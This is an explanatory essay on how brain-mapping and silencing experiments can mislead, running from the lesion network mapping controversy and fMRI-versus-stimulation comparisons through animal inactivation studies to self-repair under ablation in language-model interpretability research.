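Van den Heuvel noticed the problem in December 2024 while applying the method to schizophrenia, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*. The published network for psychosis looked like the ones for addiction, depression, migraine and vertigo. His team then compared 102 networks from 72 studies. The insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal cortex appeared in as many as 74% of them.

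Van den Heuvel and colleagues trace this to the arithmetic. Since every lesion's map comes from the same healthy connectome, one can compute $\mathbf{C}$ once and simply pick out the rows that match the lesions. Stack all the patients' lesions into a table $\mathbf{M}$, one row each, and the whole procedure becomes

$$\mathrm{LNM} = \sum (\mathbf{M} \times \mathbf{C})$$

where the sum runs over patients. This leaves out the thresholds, but it hardly matters: the short version took under ten seconds where the standard software took 10 to 12 hours, and the two sets of maps correlated at 0.96 on average.

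Suppose now that the lesions have nothing to do with one another, and that each of $S$ patients has damage in one of $R$ regions, chosen at random. The expected value of the map at region $r$ is

$$E[\mathrm{LNM}_r] = \frac{S}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} C_{i,r}$$

which is the region's total connectivity multiplied by a constant. With more patients, the map settles closer to this average. Well-connected regions come out on top whatever the symptom.

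The team then ran the method on lesions that couldn't share a cause. Random lesions typically gave maps that correlated at 0.84 with the real map for patients who felt they no longer controlled their own movements. A mixture of 100 lesions from patients with various symptoms closely reproduced the network for giving up smoking, with a correlation of 0.93. Shuffling the connectome while preserving each region's overall connectivity also left the maps fairly similar, with correlations from 0.66 for neglect (in which patients ignore one side of space) to 0.94 for autism.

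The published maps as a group are less alike than The Transmitter's phrase "nearly identical" suggests. The correlations between them averaged 0.40 in absolute value, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the average shared variance is $0.40^2 + 0.25^2$, or about 22%. Many pairs are much more similar, such as amnesia and psychosis at 0.80, but the average leaves room for differences between symptoms.

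### A hub that no lesion touched

Four regions are enough to reproduce the effect. Let A be a hub that correlates at 0.6 with B, C and D, which correlate at only 0.1 with one another. Each region correlates perfectly with itself. One symptom follows lesions at B and C, and another follows lesions at C and D. Adding up the matching rows gives these maps:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions at B and C | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
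| Lesions at C and D | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| First map minus second | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

Both maps peak at A, though neither group of patients has any damage there. A might be the cause, if both symptoms arise because A has lost a region it works with. It might just as well play no part in either symptom. Both maps would peak at A either way, because the peaks depend only on correlations in healthy people.

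Subtracting one map from the other removes A and leaves B and D, the places where the two groups' lesions differ. Fox and Siddiqi regard specificity tests based on this idea as an essential part of the method. Subtraction works well against a spurious hub, but it would also remove A if A were the true cause of both symptoms, and it removes C, where damage contributed to both.

Another check is whether A's score is higher than chance would produce. There are six ways to place two lesions in different regions. Three include A and give it a score of 1.6, and the other three give it 1.2. The observed 1.2 is the lowest score A can get, so it is no higher than chance would produce, even though it is the peak. Researchers make the same kind of check when they run their methods on randomised neural networks.

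### Specificity tests

After the critique appeared, Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their data and published the result as a preprint in February 2026. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports their conclusion that the networks do differ between conditions, and that van den Heuvel's team had left out the specificity tests. Siddiqi says he had the same worry when he first encountered the method in 2018, but changed his mind after trying and failing to show that it was flawed. Fox conceded that his group had never published a clear "cookbook", so readers could easily miss how much depended on those tests.

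*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns* (2026) compared its patients' maps with those of 716 lesions that caused 22 other syndromes, and weighted each syndrome equally so that the most common ones wouldn't dominate. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* (2026) compared 21 cases with 97 lesions that caused other symptoms, and separately with randomly placed lesions.

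Van den Heuvel told Askham that no extra test can fix a method that draws every network from a single connectome. That seems too strong as a general claim. In a comparison between groups, or a correlation with symptom scores, the patients' weights add up to zero, so anything common to all the lesion maps cancels out, as A does in the table. The argument about total connectivity therefore no longer applies directly.

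But his team also found a correlation of 0.73 between two maps built from symptom scores, one for the risk of post-traumatic stress disorder and one for cognitive decline after deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease, which should have little in common. A likely explanation is that multiplying by $\mathbf{C}$ amplifies the connectome's dominant broad patterns and shrinks the finer ones, so even a difference between lesions ends up resembling one of a few standard patterns. The seven components in Pini and colleagues' language data are consistent with this. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, has since reported in a preprint that symptom-based maps for unrelated conditions also converge. She thinks the shared pattern may itself be interesting.

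### Random lesions as a baseline

Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash proposed comparing each map with maps from random lesions, region by region, which would set a higher threshold for hubs than for poorly connected regions. They also think the maps are informative, and not merely a nuisance, when they reproduce the connectome's large-scale structure.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, built a full version of this test. They moved each lesion to a random location, preserving its size and shape and how much the lesions overlapped, and then computed the map. They repeated this 10,000 times and kept a voxel only if the real lesions connected to it more consistently than the displaced lesions did in nearly all of the repetitions.

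Three symptoms had regions that passed the test. For visual deficits (40 patients), these were the visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. For amnesia (43), they included the hippocampus and the cingulate cortex, and for stuttering (20), the putamen, a deep structure involved in movement. No regions passed for migraine, for 100 synthetic lesions or for a mixture of 100 real lesions from ten datasets, although all three had appeared to have a network before the test.

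The migraine result is weaker evidence against a migraine network than it looks. The data were 11 places where earlier studies had found less grey matter in people with migraine, rather than lesions, and 11 points may be too few to detect anything. The paper's main text gives no result for addiction, which would matter more because researchers have proposed treatment targets from its network.

A map can also pass the test even if connectivity adds no information beyond the lesions' locations. Lesions that cause blindness lie mostly along the visual pathways, and visual areas correlate strongly with one another, so a map of what those lesions connect to will beat a map from random places either way. Amnesia is a better test because the lesions that cause it are more scattered.

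Cui and colleagues then separated two related symptoms. Some patients with brain damage don't realise they are paralysed, and others don't realise they are blind. Both groups' lesions were connected to the same area of the cingulate cortex. After the researchers removed this shared component by regression, the remaining connections were to motor regions in the first group and visual regions in the second. Unlike plain subtraction, this procedure keeps the shared component as a finding. That component includes only voxels that passed the random-lesion test, so in the four-region example it would exclude A, which has the lowest possible score.

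None of these tests predicts how an individual patient will do. Boes has suggested judging the maps by how well they predict symptoms in new patients, which seems the right standard. So far, the maps have improved predictions for language but have helped very little for memory. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who doesn't use the method, thinks the truth is somewhere between the two camps.

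### Finding the cause, and the direction

Fox told The Transmitter that the most important test for a clinician is whether a map helps patients. At least seven trials were relying on the method in January 2026. The small Boston trial of scan-guided TMS, whose target came partly from lesion data, had a promising result, but that result doesn't show that the map identified the cause of depression.

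A network map also doesn't show whether a doctor should excite the target or inhibit it. Hirabayashi (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, argues that correlations can't show this, or which part of a network produces the symptom. The mouse experiments in which silencing the prefrontal cortex raised its connectivity are a good reason to agree. Hirabayashi proposes that before testing the target in patients, researchers find the matching circuit in animals, switch particular regions, cell types and connections on or off, and record behaviour and activity across the whole brain. This is feasible for tremor or some kinds of memory loss, but it will be much harder for symptoms such as aphasia, which have no close counterpart in a mouse or a monkey.

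## Is a region that is active in a task needed for it?

Regions of sensory and motor cortex that are active during a task are often needed for it, but active regions elsewhere regularly aren't. Task scans record the brain while a person does something, such as speaking, whereas the connectivity maps used in stroke and depression research come mostly from people lying still. Even so, a task scan doesn't show whether the person needs the active regions to speak. The clearest counterexamples come from animal experiments in which researchers recorded neurons that closely tracked a decision, silenced that patch of cortex, and found that the animals decided almost as well as before.

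### Finding language before brain surgery

Surgeons who remove a tumour or an epileptic focus want to know which nearby tissue the patient needs for speech. Many patients have a task scan first, and some also have their language tested during electrical stimulation of the brain. In *Large-scale brain networks and intra-axial tumor surgery*, Boerger, Pahapill and colleagues (2023) liken this stimulation to a temporary lesion and say that, unlike a scan, it gives direct information about whether a region is necessary.

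Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a scan predicts the effects of stimulation. Among sites where stimulation disrupts language, sensitivity is the share that the scan marked as active. Among sites where stimulation has no effect on language, specificity is the share that the scan left unmarked. *State-of-the-art imaging for glioma surgery* cites a systematic review of language scans in which sensitivity ranged from 59% to 100% and specificity from 0% to 97%. A specificity of 0% means the scan marked every site where stimulation had no effect. The reviewers attributed these ranges to differences in tasks and scanning methods, and concluded that scans can't replace stimulation.

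Scans do better for movement. In the largest motor study that the same article cites, with 210 sites in 29 patients, sensitivity was 83% and specificity 82%. Sensitivity was only 65% in patients with glioblastoma, possibly because this tumour disturbs the link between neural activity and blood flow. *Preoperative Evaluation with fMRI of Patients with Intracranial Gliomas* reports closer agreement in 87 patients, 91.9% for touch and movement and 85.4% for language. But the two methods counted as agreeing if the centres of the areas they found were less than 5 mm apart, which doesn't measure how much extra tissue the scan marked.

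Scans can mark considerable tissue where stimulation finds no language site. In *Resting‐state functional magnetic resonance imaging versus task‐based activity for language mapping*, stimulation found language sites in 32 of 50 patients. Task scans had a sensitivity of 65.6% for these sites, and resting-state scans had a sensitivity of 100%. Stimulation found no sites in the other 18 patients, yet 14 of them had task activity in the exposed cortex and 15 had resting-state language areas there. High sensitivity is easier to reach for a method that marks language areas in nearly every patient.

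What counts as active also depends on the comparison. Voets, Ashtari and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping*, give the example of people who listen to words and make decisions about their meaning. Subtracting activity at rest leaves mostly the auditory cortex on both sides, whereas subtracting activity during a tone-judging task removes almost all the auditory activity and reveals a large network in the left hemisphere. People use language even while they lie idle, so subtracting rest removes much of the language activity the surgeon is looking for.

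Electrodes on the cortex avoid the problems of measuring blood by recording high-gamma activity, fast electrical fluctuations that increase where neurons are more active. The Hospitalist summarises a 2018 meta-analysis by Arya and colleagues, who found this activity specific but not sensitive enough, with a pooled odds ratio of 6.44. If stimulation disrupted language at one in five inactive sites, that ratio would imply disruption at about three in five active sites. High-gamma activity is therefore informative, but too uncertain for surgeons to use to decide where to cut.

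In *Spatial-Temporal Functional Mapping Combined With Cortico-Cortical Evoked Potentials*, Wang, Hays and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict, from high-gamma activity in five epilepsy patients, whether stimulating a pair of electrodes would disrupt language. Its average accuracy was 71.8%, but always guessing the more common answer can score that high. The model ranked a random critical pair (one where stimulation disrupted language) above a random non-critical pair only 43% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

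The team then added two measures of how the sites were connected. One was centrality, computed from correlations between active sites during the task. The other was the response elsewhere to single pulses at the pair in question. Average accuracy rose to 87.7%, and the ranking was now right 83% of the time. The paper gives full counts for two patients:

| Patient and predictors | Critical pairs marked | Non-critical pairs left unmarked |
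|---|---|---|
| Patient 2, activity alone | 8 of 11 | 5 of 6 |
| Patient 2, with centrality | 10 of 11 | 4 of 6 |
| Patient 2, with centrality and pulses | 9 of 11 | 5 of 6 |
| Patient 5, activity alone | 9 of 10 | 0 of 7 |
| Patient 5, with centrality | 8 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| Patient 5, with centrality and pulses | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |

In Patient 5, the model based on activity alone classified 9 of the 17 pairs correctly, one fewer than if it had called every pair critical. Nearly all the gain in accuracy in Patients 2 and 5 came from centrality, which can be measured without stimulation, although Wang and colleagues emphasise the pulses. The pulses added one correct pair in Patient 5 and none in Patient 2. With so few electrodes this could easily be luck, but it suggests that correlations between active sites are better evidence of necessity than the activity of each site alone.

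Wang and colleagues suggest a reason for each kind of error. An active site may play a minor part that other sites can cover. Stimulating an inactive site may stop speech because the current travels to a distant region that is needed for it. They cite a case in which stimulation under the temporal lobe set off discharges in a classic language area several centimetres away. In such a case, the recording may be correct even though stimulation suggests that the site is needed.

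Stimulation also misses tissue that patients need. According to Voets and colleagues, stimulating the pars orbitalis, a part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, will most likely produce no errors, yet removing it can impair sentence comprehension. In a small case series, patients developed language problems after surgeons removed tissue that was active on the scan but didn't overlap with any site where stimulation had disrupted language, though other reports contradict this. Voets and colleagues prefer to judge scans by how well patients speak after surgery. By that standard, scans are good at identifying which hemisphere is dominant for language, which is a coarser task. The result predicts naming and verbal memory after temporal lobe surgery, apparently better than the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time.

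### Faces and motion

Face perception is a better case for trusting activity. Parts of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, respond more to faces than to other things. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues showed that stimulating such tissue distorted how faces looked to a patient. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes tests at 52 fusiform sites, of which 24 were face-selective. Patients reported distortions only when researchers stimulated face-selective sites, and never when they only pretended to stimulate the brain. But the researchers acknowledge that many of the tests were informal, and some face-selective sites had no effect. Selectivity was therefore very helpful for finding sites that affect face perception, but it could not establish that any one site did.

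Even a distortion caused by stimulation is weaker evidence about the tissue under the electrode than it seems, because stimulation can also change activity in other regions. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports on a patient with electrodes in four face-selective regions. Stimulating any of them reduced face-selective activity in several of the others, including some in the opposite hemisphere.

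The middle temporal area, MT, has a similar reputation for motion. In 2025 the journal *Brain* published an argument about whether people need MT to see motion. Selma Lugtmeijer and colleagues had tested 307 stroke patients on eight visual features, such as colour, motion and texture, and found no strong link between any of them and damage to a particular area. They took this as evidence against the modular view that MT is essential for motion and another area, V4, for colour.

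Griffis and Boes objected that a lack of statistical significance isn't evidence against modularity. They noted that the study's maps did link brain damage to visual deficits before any threshold was applied. They also doubted that the sample was large enough, and wanted a direct test of V4 and MT, which would be more sensitive because searching the whole brain requires a much stricter threshold than testing two regions.

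Lugtmeijer, de Haan and Scholte (2025), in *Reply*, rejected this test because examining only the regions a theory predicts can protect the theory from contrary evidence. Their whole-brain search had easily found the link between damage to the primary visual cortex and blind areas in the visual field ($z > 6$), and they would expect a similarly clear link for MT if motion perception depended on it. Instead, the association with motion deficits peaked near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes ($z = 3.87$). Only four of the nine patients with MT damage had a motion deficit, and 21 of the 25 patients with a motion deficit had no MT damage.

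If all 307 patients took the motion test, 4 of the 9 with MT damage (44%) had a deficit, compared with 21 of the other 298 (7%). If MT damage made no difference, four or more of those nine would have a deficit about 0.3% of the time. So MT damage seems to raise the risk considerably, although strokes that reach MT may also be larger than average. But five of the nine perceived motion normally, which rules out the strict claim that any damage to MT causes a deficit.

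Lugtmeijer and colleagues point out that their sample is far larger than the single cases that established MT's reputation. But only nine of their patients are directly relevant, and the patient in the classic 1983 report had damage on both sides of the brain. They also object that defenders of the modular view have to appeal to incomplete lesions, backup pathways or compensation, but animal experiments give independent reasons to take those possibilities seriously.

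### Silencing neurons that track a decision

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained two macaques to watch a patch of motion for about a second and report its direction by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from MT and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where firing rises steadily as evidence for a target builds up. Many researchers thought LIP might be where the brain adds up this evidence.

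To measure how closely a neuron follows the choice, and not just the stimulus, the team used trials with identical stimuli. Choice probability is

$$\mathrm{CP} = P(r_1 > r_2)$$

where $r_1$ is the firing rate on a random trial that ended in the neuron's preferred choice, and $r_2$ the rate on a random trial that ended in the other. A neuron unrelated to the choice scores 0.5. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. If firing rates follow a bell curve, the two kinds of trial differ by about 0.14 standard deviations in MT and 0.74 in LIP. Anyone ranking the areas by these recordings would have put LIP first.

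Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons within about 2.5 mm of the needle, and confirmed with electrodes that the neurons were silent. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Their performance recovered when the motion appeared in a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons don't cover. LIP had ranked above MT in the recordings, but silencing it in 21 sessions reduced sensitivity by only 3.7%, which isn't distinguishable from zero, and didn't bias choices towards either target.

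Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that too little tissue had been silenced in earlier work and that the rest of the brain had made up for the loss. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue in one hemisphere and tracked the effect trial by trial. Two of their four monkeys judged motion, and the other two judged which of two flashes came first.

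In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys became less likely to choose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they got about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on that side, and 80–100% when it was on the other. By 500 trials the bias had nearly disappeared, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. Two monkeys tested at the end still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side, so the recovery was specific to the task. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a region can have a causal role in a task without being necessary for it.

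This is good evidence that LIP contributes something. Katz and colleagues found no signs of recovery within or across sessions, but if they silenced only some of the relevant neurons, the others may have compensated too quickly to notice. What LIP contributes is less clear. Silencing it biased choices without consistently reducing sensitivity. Jeurissen and colleagues would expect this if LIP weighs evidence, because LIP in the other hemisphere also represents the evidence for both options. But silencing a region that only helped the animal attend to one side of space could produce the same bias.

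### Rats and mice

*Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations* (Erlich, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar mismatch in rats. Fourteen rats heard clicks from the left and right for up to a second and earned a reward by going to the side with more clicks. Neurons in the posterior parietal cortex and the frontal orienting fields track the running difference in clicks between the sides. Researchers often compare the rat posterior parietal cortex to the monkey region that includes LIP.

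Silencing the frontal area on one side produced a bias of 52 percentage points towards that side. Silencing the parietal area produced a bias of 4.2 points, not significantly different from zero, and even doses about ten times larger made little difference. Some of the first rats showed a small effect, but only in their first session, as would be expected if the brain quickly compensated. So the team repeated the experiment in two new groups, and found no effect even on the first day.

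The frontal area was clearly needed, but perhaps not for adding up clicks. Erlich and colleagues fitted a model of the decision process to the rats' choices. In the version that best described the effect of silencing one side of the area, the rats reached their decisions normally but then reversed about half of those that favored the opposite side.

*Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2021) compared which regions were active in a task with which were needed for it, across the whole upper surface of the cortex. Mice turned a wheel towards whichever of two striped patterns had the higher contrast, or held it still if the screens were blank. A pattern first activated the visual cortex and then part of the frontal cortex. Just before the mouse moved, activity rose almost everywhere.

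The researchers then used a laser to silence 52 sites, one per trial. Only silencing the visual and frontal areas changed which way the mice turned. It shifted their choices away from the pattern on the side opposite the silenced site, by 35 percentage points for the visual area and 22 for the frontal area. Activity in the primary motor and touch areas had best distinguished trials with movement from trials without it, yet silencing these areas didn't make mice hold still more often at any laser power. Silencing the motor area only slowed the wheel, by about a fifth.

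One part of the map did predict which sites mattered. Silencing a site biased the choice more when the team could read the pattern more accurately from that site's activity. They also fitted a model of the mice's choices to the imaging data alone, and it predicted the errors that silencing would cause, such as more wrong turns after silencing the visual cortex but not after silencing the frontal cortex. This is an impressive success for observational data, but the team had included only the visual and frontal areas in the model because silencing had already shown that they mattered. Recordings alone would have left the motor and touch areas as candidates too.

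Which areas are needed also depends on the task. In *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex*, mice had to accumulate evidence over time, and silencing different areas of the dorsal cortex impaired this on different timescales.

### How a region can carry information without being needed

One possibility is that the region receives a copy of a decision made elsewhere. Its activity then predicts the outcome, as $A$ does in the toy network with a hidden driver, but silencing the region doesn't change that outcome. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* notes that researchers often interpret choice probabilities as a sign that neurons contribute to a decision, although the signal may instead be feedback from later brain areas. Zatka-Haas and colleagues think some of the movement activity in their mice may likewise be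 feedback from the circuits that start the movement.

Another possibility is that several regions share the work. Suppose that two regions each hold an estimate of the evidence with noise of variance 1, that their errors correlate at $c$, and that the animal acts on the average. The noise in the average has variance $(1+c)/2$. If the animal has to rely on one region alone, its sensitivity falls by

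$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

With independent errors, the loss is 29%. With $c = 0.9$, which is plausible if most of the noise comes from earlier areas that feed both regions, the loss is 2.5%. Even though the two regions contribute equally, that is less than the 3.7% that Katz and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero.

Silencing regions together can expose this kind of sharing. When Erlich and colleagues silenced the frontal area on both sides and the parietal area on one, the parietal silencing now produced a bias of 15.1%, so the parietal cortex probably has a weak influence that the frontal area normally overrides. The parietal cortex in the other hemisphere doesn't seem to compensate, because silencing the parietal cortex on both sides reduced accuracy by only 3.6%. Katz and colleagues also tested whether the other hemisphere compensates, by putting both targets on the side that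 the silenced LIP covers, and again saw no clear deficit.

A region may also carry information that the brain uses for something else. When Erlich and colleagues added trials with no sound, in which either choice was rewarded, silencing the parietal cortex shifted the rats' choices by 26 percentage points. When the monkeys with a silenced LIP were free to pick either target, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often. These results also show that the drug was working. In Zatka-Haas's mice, the motor cortex may have been controlling posture, fidgeting or fine paw movements, none of which affected the reward.

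Timing can help distinguish activity that contributes to a choice from activity that only reflects it. Zatka-Haas and colleagues silenced brain areas with 25-millisecond laser pulses at different moments. Silencing the visual cortex no longer affected accuracy when the pulse came more than about 130 milliseconds after the pattern appeared. For the frontal area, the limit was about 174 milliseconds. The mice typically made their choice at 273 milliseconds. Signals about which way the mouse was turning became common in the frontal area only after the movement had begun, too late to have caused the choice. So even in a region that an animal needs for a task, some of the activity that best reveals its choice may play no part in making it.

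## When interventions mislead, even with complete access

Silencing LIP in monkeys had no detectable effect on their decisions in one experiment and a clear but temporary effect in another, so even a direct intervention can leave a region's role in doubt. The result of an intervention reflects both the change itself and how the rest of the system responds to it. That response can make a part look essential when it isn't, or useless when it normally contributes a lot. AI researchers can see and edit everything inside a model, which removes some of these errors. But the rest of the model still responds to the edit, and several explanations may fit the results.

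### A skill that survives a lesion but not a drug

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The team then injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw. The rats' performance dropped sharply and their paw movements lost their usual form. This result would usually be taken to show that the rats needed that part of the cortex for the skill.

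Yet the same laboratory had already destroyed a much larger part of the motor cortex in other experiments, and the skill had survived. One rat went through both procedures. It did badly on the lowest dose of muscimol, but ten days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex, with no practice in between, it pressed the lever as well as ever. The rat is therefore unlikely to have relearned the skill with another brain region, especially as lesioned rats returned to the individual movements they had used before. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the comparison between the two procedures began by accident, when Bence Ölveczky, who led the team, damaged a rat's cortex during an injection and decided to complete the lesion.

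Otchy and colleagues think the motor cortex sends signals to deeper structures that can perform the skill by themselves, but that suddenly losing those signals disrupts these structures until they readjust. Adding unexpected signals seems to disrupt them too. In five other rats, stimulating the motor cortex with light, too weakly to move a resting paw, also disrupted the lever presses.

Nobody has mapped the circuit for this skill in rats, so the team tested the explanation in zebra finches, whose song circuit is well known. A region called Nif excites another called HVC, which the birds need to sing properly. Five birds lost Nif on both sides and sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Five others received muscimol in Nif and typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC. The same dose injected just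 above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug injected into Nif probably hadn't leaked into HVC.

The researchers then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. Only four of the 11 operations removed more than 80% of Nif, and most of the analysis uses those four birds. HVC's activity dropped at once, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The songs returned to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC returned to normal by the third. A simulation in which HVC neurons became easier to excite after losing their input recovered in a similar way. It also predicted that songs would at first slow down and break off early, as the birds' songs did.

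Otchy and colleagues call a region permissive for a behaviour if other circuits need its activity to keep working but get no essential information from it. An instructive region supplies information or computation that the other circuits can't get elsewhere. Silencing either kind with a drug can ruin the behaviour, so the effect alone doesn't show which kind the region is. This doubt also applies to the positive results from silencing in rats and mice, such as the large bias after silencing the rat's frontal orienting fields.

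Recovery from the lesion involved a kind of compensation, because HVC had to readjust before the birds could sing again. So the lesion result isn't simply right and the drug result wrong. The drug shows what happens before the brain readjusts, and the lesion shows what the brain can do afterwards. Neither result alone shows what Nif normally contributes. Together, they make it unlikely that Nif stored the song, because the birds recovered it without practice.

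### When another region fills in

Interventions can also mislead in the opposite way, when silencing a region that does contribute changes little. *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) reports the mouse experiments in which planning activity recovered after brief silencing of one hemisphere but not of both. The recovered activity matched the detailed pattern for the movement the mouse was planning, so the information must have come from the other hemisphere. After the researchers cut the corpus callosum, each hemisphere could maintain its planning activity independently.

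Eye movements are a similar case. According to *Methods matter*, stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, makes an animal's eyes jump. Permanently destroying one causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. Someone who destroyed only one at a time, and waited long enough before testing the animal, would wrongly conclude that neither area is involved in eye movements.

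*What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, describes a trade-off that every method of silencing tissue faces. Silencing too little may leave enough tissue to support the behaviour, while silencing too much disrupts neighbouring areas. Impairments also tend to be worst soon after the silencing and to keep changing for a long time, so a region's measured importance depends partly on when researchers test it.

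### Self-repair in language models

If someone removes part of a language model, later layers may produce different outputs that offset the loss, because they work on whatever activations the earlier layers produce. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. Unlike HVC's healing, which took days, it requires no lasting change to the model, whose weights stay fixed while it answers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Each head adds its output to a running total that passes through the layers. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a head directly raises the score, or logit, of the correct next token. This is its direct effect, DE. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the change in the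 score:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 and replacing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

In experiments on several families of models, the rest of the model partly compensated when a head was removed. This happened for many heads, and on ordinary text as well as specially built sentences. The amount of compensation varied enormously from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

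Part of the repair needs no other component to respond. Just before computing its scores, the model divides the running total by a number $S$ that is proportional to the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If the head is in the last layer, with nothing after it except this division,

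$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the score is 10, a head contributes 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets nearly two fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda give around 30% as a rough indication of the typical figure.

Another part of the repair comes from neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If the head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. $C$ plays the same role in the second toy network. The neurons that do this vary with the text. For one head in a small model, no single neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

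It is odd that training produces backups for parts that never fail. Rushing and Nanda speculate that each layer improves on a running guess at the next token. They suggest that several heads can do the same job, and whichever comes first leaves less for the others to do. Heads that act as backups on one kind of sentence sometimes do the same job on other text, which supports this idea. But heads with certain basic jobs don't seem to have backups at all, which is evidence against it.

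Rushing and Nanda aren't too worried that self-repair will undermine the search for circuits, the small sets of components behind a particular behaviour. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important attention head still stands out even if self-repair hides half of its effect. This argument fails when self-repair hides nearly all of the effect.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a misleading intervention on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for this. Removing all three only reduces the lead of the right name over the wrong one from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their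 individual effects.

Their method for finding backups compares a head's importance before and after the removal of a known set $\mathcal S$:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ once } \mathcal S \text{ is gone} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

Scoring heads after removing the three main ones ranked a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. The result depended on which heads were removed. When the team removed other trios that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, no better than guessing. The team also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement that tests one part of the intact model at a time. The method works only if researchers already know which heads are the main ones.

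### Do the backups switch on?

Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that the compensating parts are always active and oppose the main signal, and that removing the signal only ends their opposition.

Researchers asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set such a neuron to a series of values instead of deleting it. They express each value as a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between.

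Standard ablations look rather arbitrary on this scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 2, and each unit of $\lambda$ changes the activation by 1, so setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2. Besides removing the sign of truth, the ablation pushes the neuron twice as far from the midpoint in the "false" direction as the false statement does.

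A backup that switches on should contribute the same amount until the signal falls below some level, and then more. A standing opposition should follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the part's contribution to the verdict, "own" is its contribution at the halfway point, and a negative $\gamma$ means the part works against the main signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line at three doses and tested it at two doses in between, where the R² was 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those worked against the signal. On the GPT-2 sentences about Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven worked against the signal.

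The two papers conflict less than they seem to. A part with own = 1 and $\gamma = -1$ contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. It would look dormant and then appear to switch on, although its rule never changed. Finding it would still require Gong's method, but Ahmad's result matters for prediction, because a small dose would be enough to estimate the effect of complete removal.

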